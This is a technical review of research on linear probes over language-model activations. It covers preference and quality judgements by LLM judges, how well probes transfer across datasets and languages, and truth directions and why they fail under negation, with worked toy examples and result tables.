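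The researchers centred each copy's activation by subtracting the average for its digit, then took the difference between the two copies. Centring cancels the effect of the digits. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 5 when the digit is "1" and 1 when it is "2". The second is 1 if the digit names the better text and −1 if it names the worse one. When text 1 is better, the two copies give (5, 1) and (1, −1), a difference of (4, 2). When text 2 is better, they give (5, −1) and (1, 1), a difference of (4, −2). The 4 comes only from the digits. If each text is better equally often, the average activation is (5, 0) for "1" and (1, 0) for "2". Subtracting these averages first changes the differences to (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the sign of the second coordinate shows which text is better.

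The unsupervised probe is the first principal component of these differences, and the supervised one is a logistic regression with human labels.

Three of the six datasets concern text quality. For NEWSROOM and SummEval, human raters scored summaries of news articles for fluency, coherence, relevance and similar qualities. For HANNA, they scored short stories for qualities such as empathy, surprise and complexity. The raters scored each text separately, so Maiya and colleagues converted the scores into pairwise preferences.

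The other three datasets test common sense. Each ROCStories item is a short story with two possible endings, only one of which fits. In MCTACO, the model has to pick the more sensible of two answers to a question about a passage. In CaTeRS, the model is given the events of a story in scrambled order and has to pick which of two comes first.

Probes could clearly decode a preference on all of these. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 123 billion parameters. In every case except the smallest model, unsupervised probes agreed with the labels better than the model's own answers did, even when those answers were averaged over both orders of the two texts. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still, especially on text quality. In the Gemma 2 family, they also beat versions of the models fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

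### Transfer between six datasets

To test for general features, Maiya and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and applied it to the other five, using Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the F1 scores of the supervised probes. The last row gives the scores of the unsupervised probes, with a range where the five probes trained on other datasets scored differently.

| Trained on | Tested on NEWSROOM | SummEval | HANNA | ROCStories | MCTACO | CaTeRS |
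|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | – | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | – | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| HANNA | 0.65 | 0.63 | – | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| ROCStories | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | – | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| MCTACO | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.99 | – | 0.77 |
| CaTeRS | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | – |
| Any other dataset, unsupervised | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

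F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On balanced data, coin flips have a precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. Always answering "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.67. The supervised scores average 0.73 and the unsupervised ones 0.83, but twelve of the thirty supervised scores are 0.67 or lower. An F1 of 0.63 could come from a probe that is right 63% of the time, or from a useless one that outputs "yes" at random in 85% of cases. The weaker half of the supervised results is therefore poor evidence of transfer.

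On the three text-quality datasets, supervised probes trained on the common-sense datasets ROCStories and MCTACO have an average F1 of 0.75, while probes from the other text-quality datasets average 0.64. For example, NEWSROOM and SummEval contain nearly the same questions about summaries of news articles, yet probes transfer between them with an F1 of only 0.63 and 0.66. A probe trained on the story endings in ROCStories scores 0.78 and 0.77 on the same two datasets. We would expect the opposite pattern if the model used one representation for the quality of prose and another for common sense.

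The unsupervised probes' scores hardly depend on the training data. On any test dataset, the scores of the five unsupervised probes trained on other datasets differ by at most 0.01. The supervised probes trained on ROCStories and MCTACO also come within 0.02 of the unsupervised score on every test dataset. Seven or eight of the twelve probes seem to rank examples in much the same way.

### Perpendicular directions with similar verdicts

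The cosines seem to contradict this. Maiya and colleagues found that most pairs of unsupervised directions had a cosine above 0.7 in absolute value, while the cosines between supervised directions were "narrowly centred around zero". They infer that contrast pairs bring out task-independent features of judgement, and that training on labels shifts a probe from these features towards the specifics of its task.

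That cannot be the full explanation, because some of these supervised probes transfer almost perfectly. The MCTACO probe gets about 99% of ROCStories pairs right. If a probe trained on ROCStories is equally accurate, the two can disagree on at most 2% of pairs, whatever the angle between them. An accuracy of 99% corresponds to a Mahalanobis cosine similarity of about 0.92 with an ideal ROCStories probe, under the bell-curve assumptions of the previous section.

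Two probes can agree closely even when the angle between them is wide, if the data vary much more along a direction they share than along the others, as with the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) in the previous section. That may be true of the supervised probes here. The centred differences vary most along the first principal component, and if the two classes lie far apart on it, a small weight there is enough to separate them. Most of the length of the weight vector can then lie in directions where the data hardly vary. Many different choices of those directions can also fit the training data, because each probe has more weights (8,192) than training examples (5,000).

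If this freedom explains the low cosines, two supervised probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset should also be nearly perpendicular. Maiya and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their near-zero cosines aren't evidence that the six tasks have separate representations.

Noisy labels would add to the problem. Raters can reasonably disagree about which of two stories is more surprising, whereas each ROCStories item has an ending that its writers intended to be right. A flexible probe trained on the raters' preferences will use some of its weights to fit noise in the ratings, which doesn't help on any other dataset. This would explain why text-quality probes transfer badly even to each other. CaTeRS fits this explanation less well, because its supervised probes transfer worst of all, with an average of 0.65, even though the order of events is a factual matter.

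Noise can't be the only difference between the two kinds of probe, though, because supervised probes do better than unsupervised ones on new examples from their own dataset, and fitting noise wouldn't help with those. Supervised probes must also have learned something specific from the labels, such as the habits of a particular group of raters. So this part of Maiya and colleagues' explanation seems right, although their cosines make the probes look more different than they are.

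### What the common direction might encode

The unsupervised results are consistent with a single direction shared by all six tasks, but the tasks also share a prompt format. Every prompt offers two numbered options, starts an answer and ends in a digit, and the probe uses the activation at that digit. Anything that varies with whether the digit fits could therefore produce a shared direction.

The probes may be detecting whether the model assigned the digit a high probability. At the preceding word, "Choice", the model has computed probabilities for "1" and "2". An axis running from probable to improbable digits would work on every task to the extent that the model's predictions matched the labels. It would transfer perfectly between tasks without representing anything about the quality of the texts beyond the answer the model was about to give.

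Unsupervised probes beat the models' own answers, which counts against this, since an axis that merely repeated those answers should do no better. But this evidence isn't decisive, because the model read a verdict in one condition and had to produce one in the other, and its predictions may differ between the two.

Unsupervised probes from the text-quality datasets score 0.78 on CaTeRS, where the task is to pick which event comes first in a story. The earlier event is not better than the later one, so the shared axis is more likely to represent something like "this answer fits the question" than "this text is good". A sharper test would be to ask which summary is *less* coherent. The correct digit would then refer to the worse text, so a direction for the quality of the chosen text would rank the wrong answer higher, while a direction for fitting answers would still rank the correct one higher.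 Replacing the digits with letters or names would show how much of the similarity comes from the verdict tokens.

Supervised and unsupervised probes also differ in how their performance changes with depth. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, supervised probes improve smoothly and perform best 40–50% of the way through the model. Unsupervised probes jump from an F1 of about 0.5 to about 0.8 at a particular layer, which comes earlier in larger models. Maiya and colleagues suggest that information about the preference is present in earlier layers, before it becomes the most prominent difference between the two prompts. Unsupervised probes depend on this prominence, and researchers have proved that the method can pick out arbitrary features when something else is more prominent. Maiya and colleagues also cite findings that a phrase such as "You are a smart professor"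 can change how well probes perform.

### Removing the probe direction

To find out whether models use these directions, Maiya and colleagues repeated the ordinary prompting experiment on MT-Bench while removing the probe direction *p* from the last token's activation *x*:

$$x'=x-\frac{x\cdot p}{p\cdot p}\,p$$

In the toy example from the first section, subtracting (2, −1) from (3, 1) gives (1, 2), the activation of the false sentence. A model whose activations differed only in this way could no longer distinguish the two sentences.

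They applied this after every layer in five models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Removing the supervised direction changed the judge's F1 by between 0.00 and 0.03, and removing the unsupervised one changed it by between −0.01 and 0.03. The largest change was a slight improvement in the 70-billion-parameter model. They regard this as evidence that the probes do not identify features the model uses for evaluation, although in the main text of their paper they refer to features "used by a given model".

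They offer two possible explanations for the result. Many directions may separate good verdicts from bad ones, so the model can still use the others after losing one. Alternatively, the model may use different features to express a judgement than to assess a verdict already written. Their probes use the activation at the digit, but the model has to choose the digit one token earlier.

The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, and it is a weak test of use in other ways. The probe directions came from the last layer and may not represent the same thing in earlier layers. F1 can also stay constant while individual verdicts change in both directions. For the supervised probes, removing the weight vector may leave most of the signal intact. If the angle between the weights and the activation pattern were as wide here as Mehrafarin and Konstas found in Llama 3.1 8B, projecting out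 the weights would leave about 95% of the length of the difference between the classes. This objection is weaker for the unsupervised direction, because a principal component is itself a direction along which the activations vary, so the null result for that direction is harder to dismiss.

### Preferences missing from the verdict

Because probes over the digit may reflect an assessment of the verdict, an alternative is to read the activations before the judge gives a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this for 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families. For each judge and benchmark, they reduced the activations to 48 principal components and trained a separate logistic regression probe on them.

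Mukherjee and Sitaram's main test used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, which consists of pairs in which the answer that looks better follows the instruction less well. Maiya and colleagues had already trained probes on ordinary LLMBar comparisons and found that the probes lost less accuracy than prompting did on all but one of the adversarial subsets. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the adversarial pairs for both training and testing. Their probes agreed with the human labels in 84.6% of cases, compared with 45.6% for the judges' verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers.

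Much of this gap reflects length, because choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the linear effect of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probes still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. So a little over half of the probes' margin above chance remains after the controls, and something in the activations predicts human preference beyond the measured surface features.

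The gap depends heavily on the benchmark. The table gives average accuracies over the 50 judges, along with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
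| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The probes help most where length predicts the label. Across the eight benchmarks, the gain from a smaller version of the probe tended to be larger where the length-only classifier was more accurate (rank correlation 0.90). On two further tasks, in which the judge scored one answer at a time, reading the activations gave no advantage. So a judge's activations don't always contain a better judgement than its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that probes help when the error arises as the judge turns its internal state into a verdict.

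They also tested transfer between benchmarks, and it mostly failed. Applying a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 changed accuracy by −0.29. If that change is relative to the judges' verdicts there, the probe's accuracy was well below chance, which might happen if it had learned to favour short answers and longer ones tended to be right in RewardBench 2. When they left one benchmark out of training at a time and tested on it, the probe beat the verdicts on only one of the eight. However, a probe trained on several pooled datasets gained 0.03 on a dataset outside its training set, so there may be a small common component.

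This seems at odds with the transfer that Maiya and colleagues found, but the studies differ in at least two ways that could matter. Maiya and colleagues used contrast pairs that state a verdict, while the later study recorded activations before any verdict. The later study also includes benchmarks on which length almost determines the label, so a supervised probe is likely to learn a rule that won't hold elsewhere. Testing contrast-pair probes on the eight benchmarks would help to separate these explanations.

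Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges. Copying in activations from another run began to flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the model, in line with other work that traces the circuits of LLM judges. They then found a direction for length in each judge and projected it out, which removed the bias towards longer answers but did not change agreement with human labels. Evidently the judges didn't start using the preference signal once the competing bias was gone, even though a probe could read it. The depth at which intervention could change a judge's verdict was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much its probe gained. They therefore claim that preferences are decodable and that activations influence verdicts, but not that a judge used the probe's direction to reach its verdict.

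### Reasoning scores, relevance and unstable verdicts

Small models can also contain information about quality that their outputs don't reflect. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions from three mathematics and science benchmarks. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on logicality, factuality, fluency, informativeness and consistency with the problem. The researchers then gave the same evaluation prompts to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained classifiers on those models' activations to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores.

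The classifiers reached an F1 of roughly 50–60% when predicting the exact score, and 80–90% when only separating scores of 4 and 5 from the rest. On most tasks this was over 20 points better than asking the small model for a score. Li and colleagues propose that evaluating a text requires less capacity than generating one. But the labels are DeepSeek's scores, so a classifier could do well by predicting that model's biases. Some of the classifiers were nonlinear, although averaging over tokens and using logistic regression most often worked best.

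The main results are for classifiers trained and tested on the same benchmark and the same quality. A small model might have a single representation of "this solution is wrong" that predicts all five scores, or it might represent fluency and logic separately. High accuracy on each score is consistent with both possibilities. Testing the logicality classifier on fluency scores could have helped distinguish them, particularly for fluent solutions with faulty logic.

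In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes transfer between languages. Six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether a passage answers a search query, and probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model's answer. On a collection of English web searches, the researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare how well the probes and the models' own answers agreed with human labels. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

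When any degree of relevance counted as relevant, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had a kappa of 0.346, compared with 0.185 for the model's answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answers did slightly better than the probe (0.381 compared with 0.354). Under a stricter definition of relevance, all three Qwen models' answers did better than their probes. Some of the probes' advantage seems to come from correcting the models' skewed use of the rating scale. Aya-Expanse-8B gave the top grade to 37% of passages, while human assessors gave it to under 6%, and a probe trained on human labels learns how often humans give each grade.

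To test transfer across languages, Bernardelle and colleagues used 250 queries in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu, with one relevant and one irrelevant passage per query. They trained probes in one language and tested them in the others. These probes recovered some information about relevance, mostly in the middle and late layers, but did worse than probes trained in the test language. The partial transfer makes it unlikely that the probes depend only on particular words. It doesn't show that relevance shares a direction with other judgements, because the question and the prompt were the same throughout.

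A probe can also predict how stable a verdict is. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four judges compare pairs of answers in both orders and recorded whether the preferred answer changed. It changed for 32% to 50% of 534 JudgeBench pairs, depending on the judge. Repeating the same order changed none of the verdicts on a sample of 100 pairs, so random variation does not explain the changes.

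Linear probes predicted flips from the activation just before the verdict in the original order, with an AUROC between 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. These AUROCs were 0.062 to 0.113 higher than those of a baseline that combined the judge's choice, its stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two verdicts and the lengths of the answers. Shaik and colleagues then applied the probes, without refitting them, to 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench, where the AUROC was between 0.685 and 0.853.

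Shaik and colleagues' frozen probe transferred between two judging benchmarks, even though it read the activations before the verdict, as the probes in *Opening LLM Judges* had. Reading before the verdict is therefore not enough to prevent transfer. An important difference may be the labels. Whether a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places means the same thing on both benchmarks, whereas human preferences can follow different conventions on each. But Shaik and colleagues also used the same prompt for both benchmarks, and their probes predict the judge's sensitivity to order rather than which answer is better.

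## Probes on true and false statements

Researchers looking for a general representation of truth have worked mostly with short factual sentences, such as "Bhopal is in India", because nobody disputes whether they are true, whereas human raters can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is more coherent. The researchers record the model's activations as it reads each sentence, usually without asking it for an answer. Because they write the sentences themselves, they can change one feature at a time, such as the topic, the language or the presence of the word "not". Negation has been the hardest of these to handle, and much of what researchers know about truth directions comes from trying to explain why.

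### The truth direction and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to sort true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. None of their training statements contained a negation. In the post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that the network failed on negated statements. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

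Marks and Tegmark studied the problem in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They first looked for where a model represents a sentence as true or false. They took a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. In some layers, replacing only the activation at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". Later studies have mostly read activations at that position.

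They then compared datasets that each follow one template, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". The axis along which the city sentences varied most also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" was opposite to the direction for "*x* is smaller than *y*", while in the largest model the two directions were the same. For city sentences and their negations, the two directions were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, at right angles in later layers, and the same in layers after that.

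Training probes on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified over 95% of sentences about the meanings of Spanish words.

Negated sentences also helped to rule out the alternative explanation that the probes detect likely text. The largest model tended to assign higher probability to true sentences about cities than to false ones (a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability), but for negated sentences the correlation was −0.63. For example, France was the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text, which did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable. The truth probes must therefore have used more than likelihood.

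This left open why a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones. The model might have a separate truth direction for each form, or one general direction that training on affirmative sentences alone does not isolate.

### A second direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argued for a general direction accompanied by a second one that reverses under negation. They used statements on six topics, such as chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors, and inserted "not" to make a negated version of each. For each statement, they approximated the activation as

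$$\hat a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The flipping direction *t*_P does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it points the opposite way, towards the false statements. They fitted both directions together by least squares on all the training statements.

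In two dimensions, let *t*_G be (1, 0) and *t*_P be (0, 2). After subtracting the averages, the model's activations for four sentences are:

- (1, 2) for "Paris is in France", which is true
- (−1, −2) for "Paris is in Japan", which is false
- (1, −2) for "Paris is not in Japan", which is true
- (−1, 2) for "Paris is not in France", which is false

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences points along (1, 2), the sum of *t*_G and *t*_P. It scores the true one at 5 and the false one at −5. But it scores the true negated sentence at 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one at −1 + 4 = 3, so it ranks the false one higher. Training on all four sentences fixes this, because the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The *t*_P components cancel and the probe points along *t*_G.

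How badly the affirmative probe fails depends on which signal is stronger. Its score for a true negated statement is

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

which is negative whenever the flipping signal is the stronger one. The table adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate and varies the strength of the flipping signal.

| Flipping signal relative to general signal | Affirmative probe on affirmative statements (AUROC) | Affirmative probe on negated statements (AUROC) | Probe along *t*_G on either form (AUROC) |
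|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Equally strong | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Twice as strong | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The affirmative probe does best on affirmative statements in the same cases where it does worst on negated ones, so a researcher who tested it only on affirmative statements would not notice the problem. The general probe does slightly worse on affirmative statements because it does not use a signal that is informative for them.

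The flipping direction can be interpreted through the product τ*p*, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". Its value depends on whether the sentence would be true without the "not", or more loosely, on whether the city and the country belong together. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that models may represent close association separately from truth.

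### One code or two

Bürger and colleagues mainly used LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. In that model, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of the fitting, its AUROC was close to 1 for both kinds of statement. The flipping direction's AUROC on those topics was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

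Two unrelated codes could also produce this success on both forms, which weakens it as evidence for a single code. Suppose a model marked the truth of affirmative statements along (1, 1) and that of negated statements along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Its activations would be exactly those of the equal-strength case above, and the direction (1, 0) would separate true from false statements in both forms. A general direction and a flipping direction can describe any pair of truth directions, because *t*_G is half their sum and *t*_P half their difference, so the equation can't show on its own that affirmative and negated statements share a code.

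Better evidence comes from testing probes on forms of statement they were not trained on. Bürger and colleagues joined statements with "and" or "or", and translated some of the originals into German. A probe trained on affirmative and negated English statements transferred well to all of these. For each topic and form, they also averaged the activations of true and false statements separately, then looked for the main axes of variation among the averages. With affirmative and negated statements, two axes accounted for over 60% of the variance, and their cosine similarities with the general and flipping directions were 0.98 and 0.97. No third major axis appeared when they added the compound and German statements, although we would expect one if each form had its own direction.

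Some truth-related information lies outside this plane. After the researchers projected out both directions, a probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. When they added compound statements to its training data, it worked again on compound statements about other topics. So besides the general direction, the model seems to have features specific to single topics, and perhaps a weak one specific to compound statements. This matches the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis that Ying and colleagues later proposed.

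Logistic regression also does well when the training data include both affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of training, its accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 93.9% for a classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from *t*_G and a direction for the presence of "not". Including negated statements in the training data seems to affect accuracy on new topics more than the choice between these two methods does.

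### Where in the model negation takes effect

Bürger and colleagues analysed only the twelfth layer, because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

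Probes trained on simple statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. They ranked negated statements well in the middle layers, a difference between layers that tests on ordinary statements alone would not have shown.

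To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions accounts for. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. Variance grows with the square of a signal's strength, so the flipping signal was about twice as strong, as in the last row of the table above. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, as in the row where the affirmative probe performs at chance. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the flipping direction, whose share was shrinking. The comparison with the table is rough because the table is for perpendicular directions and difference-of-means probes, whereas Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression.

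Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane appears at one stage of the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. At layer 12, the same geometry can be described as one code for truth or as two, one for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. In later layers, the truth directions for affirmative and negated facts come together, which two unrelated codes would not explain.

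*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mechanism for the reversal. The paper traces how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B complete phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention first moves information about the "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then moves a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. If models process factual sentences in the same way, an early-layer probe reads activations in which the model has connected Paris with France but has not yet applied the "not". Zhou and colleagues did not train truth probes, so their evidence about the reversal is indirect.

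The claim that only capable models have a consistent truth direction also depends on the choice of layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, using the six topics from *Truth is Universal*. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics with successful transfer to negation |
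|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue from these results that the inconsistency comes from the model, not from the probe as Levinstein and Herrmann claimed. The four kinds of probe performed about equally well in the more capable models, which supports this view. Bao and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes on statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so a probe evidently can't produce a truth direction from activations that contain none.

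But they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the general and flipping signals are about equally strong. Small differences between topics would decide which signal is stronger there, so we might expect success on four topics out of six. Testing it a few layers deeper might well have given six out of six. An AUROC of 0.5 is also a low threshold for success. The trend with capability may still be real, since Marks and Tegmark found a similar one for number comparisons, but we would need to compare the models at all layers to tell whether weaker models lack a consistent direction or only form it in later layers.

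### Arithmetic and counting

Facts about cities require little more than recall, but Poulis and colleagues also used statements that the model has to work out. Some are equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Others require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. The table gives some of their results at layer 25. Its "recall" tasks are simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and".

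| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-operation equations | Recall tasks (average) | 0.96 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Two-operation equations | Three-operation equations | below 0.65 |

The transfer from equations to facts is some of the best evidence for a shared code. Equations and sentences about cities have hardly any words in common, so shared vocabulary can't easily explain it. Likelihood can't easily explain it either. The AUROC averaged 0.96 over three tasks, so it was at least 0.88 on negated facts, even if the other two scores were perfect. A probe for likely text should have mostly ranked the false negated statements above the true ones.

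Transfer also fails between tasks that look much more alike. A probe trained on counting tasks with two cities performs near chance on lists of five, probably because the model can solve the shorter task by checking whether each city is in the country instead of counting. When Poulis and colleagues varied the list length, even probes trained on the task itself did worse once the list reached three cities, and going from three to five made little further difference.

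The researchers argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain the failed transfer, since a probe trained on counting over five cities reached 0.82. That result shows that something about the label is decodable, but the probe could be using partial cues that only correlate with the right count. The researchers also did not check how often the models answer these questions correctly. If a model has not worked out the count by the full stop, its activations there contain no judgement for a general truth probe to detect. The probes may therefore fail on hard statements because the model has made no judgement, because the judgement is stored elsewhere, or because the model represents computed results differently. Comparing the probe's performance on statements that the model judges correctly with its performance on the others would help to distinguish these explanations.

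### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the prompt doesn't indicate that truth matters. Poulis and colleagues repeated theirs with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the recall tasks, the probes trained with and without this instruction were nearly perpendicular. But probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in much the same direction as each other.

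Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still use the same signal, but here the transfer results also suggest that the signal changed. Probes trained without the instruction lost accuracy when tested with it. The loss was sharp at certain layers for simple and negated facts, large throughout for counting, and milder for arithmetic. But the instruction improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. With instructions, probes trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 1.0 on the recall tasks, and those trained on two-operation equations had 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor.

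In the control experiments, the probe direction stayed close to the original when the prompt began with the question but did not end with "Answer". It moved away when a meaningless sentence replaced the question and "Answer" stayed at the end, though less far than with the real question. So the largest change requires both a request for a verdict and a cue to give it. At that cue, the model's activation has to help determine the next word, which will be its verdict. The probe may then be reading the answer the model is about to give, as may also have been the case for the contrast-pair probes on text quality. Good transfer between tasks under a shared instruction could come from a shared representation of "yes" or "correct" instead of a shared representation of truth in the text.

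### Wider comparisons

The 2024 LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* compared eight ways of finding a direction on 18 datasets at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, which gave about 1,500 probes. The datasets ranged from facts about cities to the sentiment of reviews, where the task is to classify a stated verdict as right or wrong. The post measured "recovered accuracy", which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a share of the accuracy that probes can reach when trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference-of-means probe trained on the topic-classification dataset DBpedia, recovered 92.8% on average.

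Recovered accuracy overstates transfer when the reference accuracy is low. If the best probe for a two-way task is right 62% of the time, random guessing recovers about 80% of that accuracy. The datasets also formed three clusters that matched the research papers they came from, each with its own style of prompt. Some of the transfer may therefore depend on shared wording or format. The post also suggests that truth may have several correlated representations.

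In a comment on the post, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reports that in LLaMA-2-13B, including negated sentences in a probe's training data helped with other negated sentences but usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse. The two-dimensional example would predict this, because a probe that does not use the flipping signal loses information that is useful on affirmative sentences.

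Mendozza and Søgaard tested models against the four criteria for belief from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy and also met the criterion of use, since steering along the probe directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate in all the models. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, a positive result for uniformity. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some undemanding philosophical accounts.

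As with any joint probe, the result for uniformity could come from adding together separate directions for each domain. The moderate result for coherence also matters, but even a high result would not settle the question. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to contain many roughly coherent structures, so coherence would not show which one should be called belief.

### When the statement is an answer

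Probes trained on plain statements also work to some extent on answers to questions. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated facts and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, pairing each question with one right and one wrong answer. The probes did better than chance, and generally better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is hard to explain if the model represents the truth of facts and the correctness of exam answers separately. However, the probes trained on MMLU are a weak baseline, because they had only about 4,000 training examples, including many questions that the model probably could not answer.

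When the prompt began with five solved examples, making three of them wrong had almost no effect on the probes' results. The probes seem to track the final answer rather than the general reliability of the text. They also transferred to questions about a passage in the prompt and to summaries that either fit or misrepresented an article. In these tasks, an answer or summary is right if it agrees with the text provided, whether or not that text agrees with the facts the model learned in training.

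Bao and colleagues also tested the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that about four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong, but also that it accepted nearly two thirds of all the wrong answers. A probe that separates simple true and false statements almost perfectly may therefore catch only a minority of a model's own mistakes, at least at the threshold they used. In many of those cases, the model presumably doesn't know the answer, so its activations can't indicate whether what it wrote is true.

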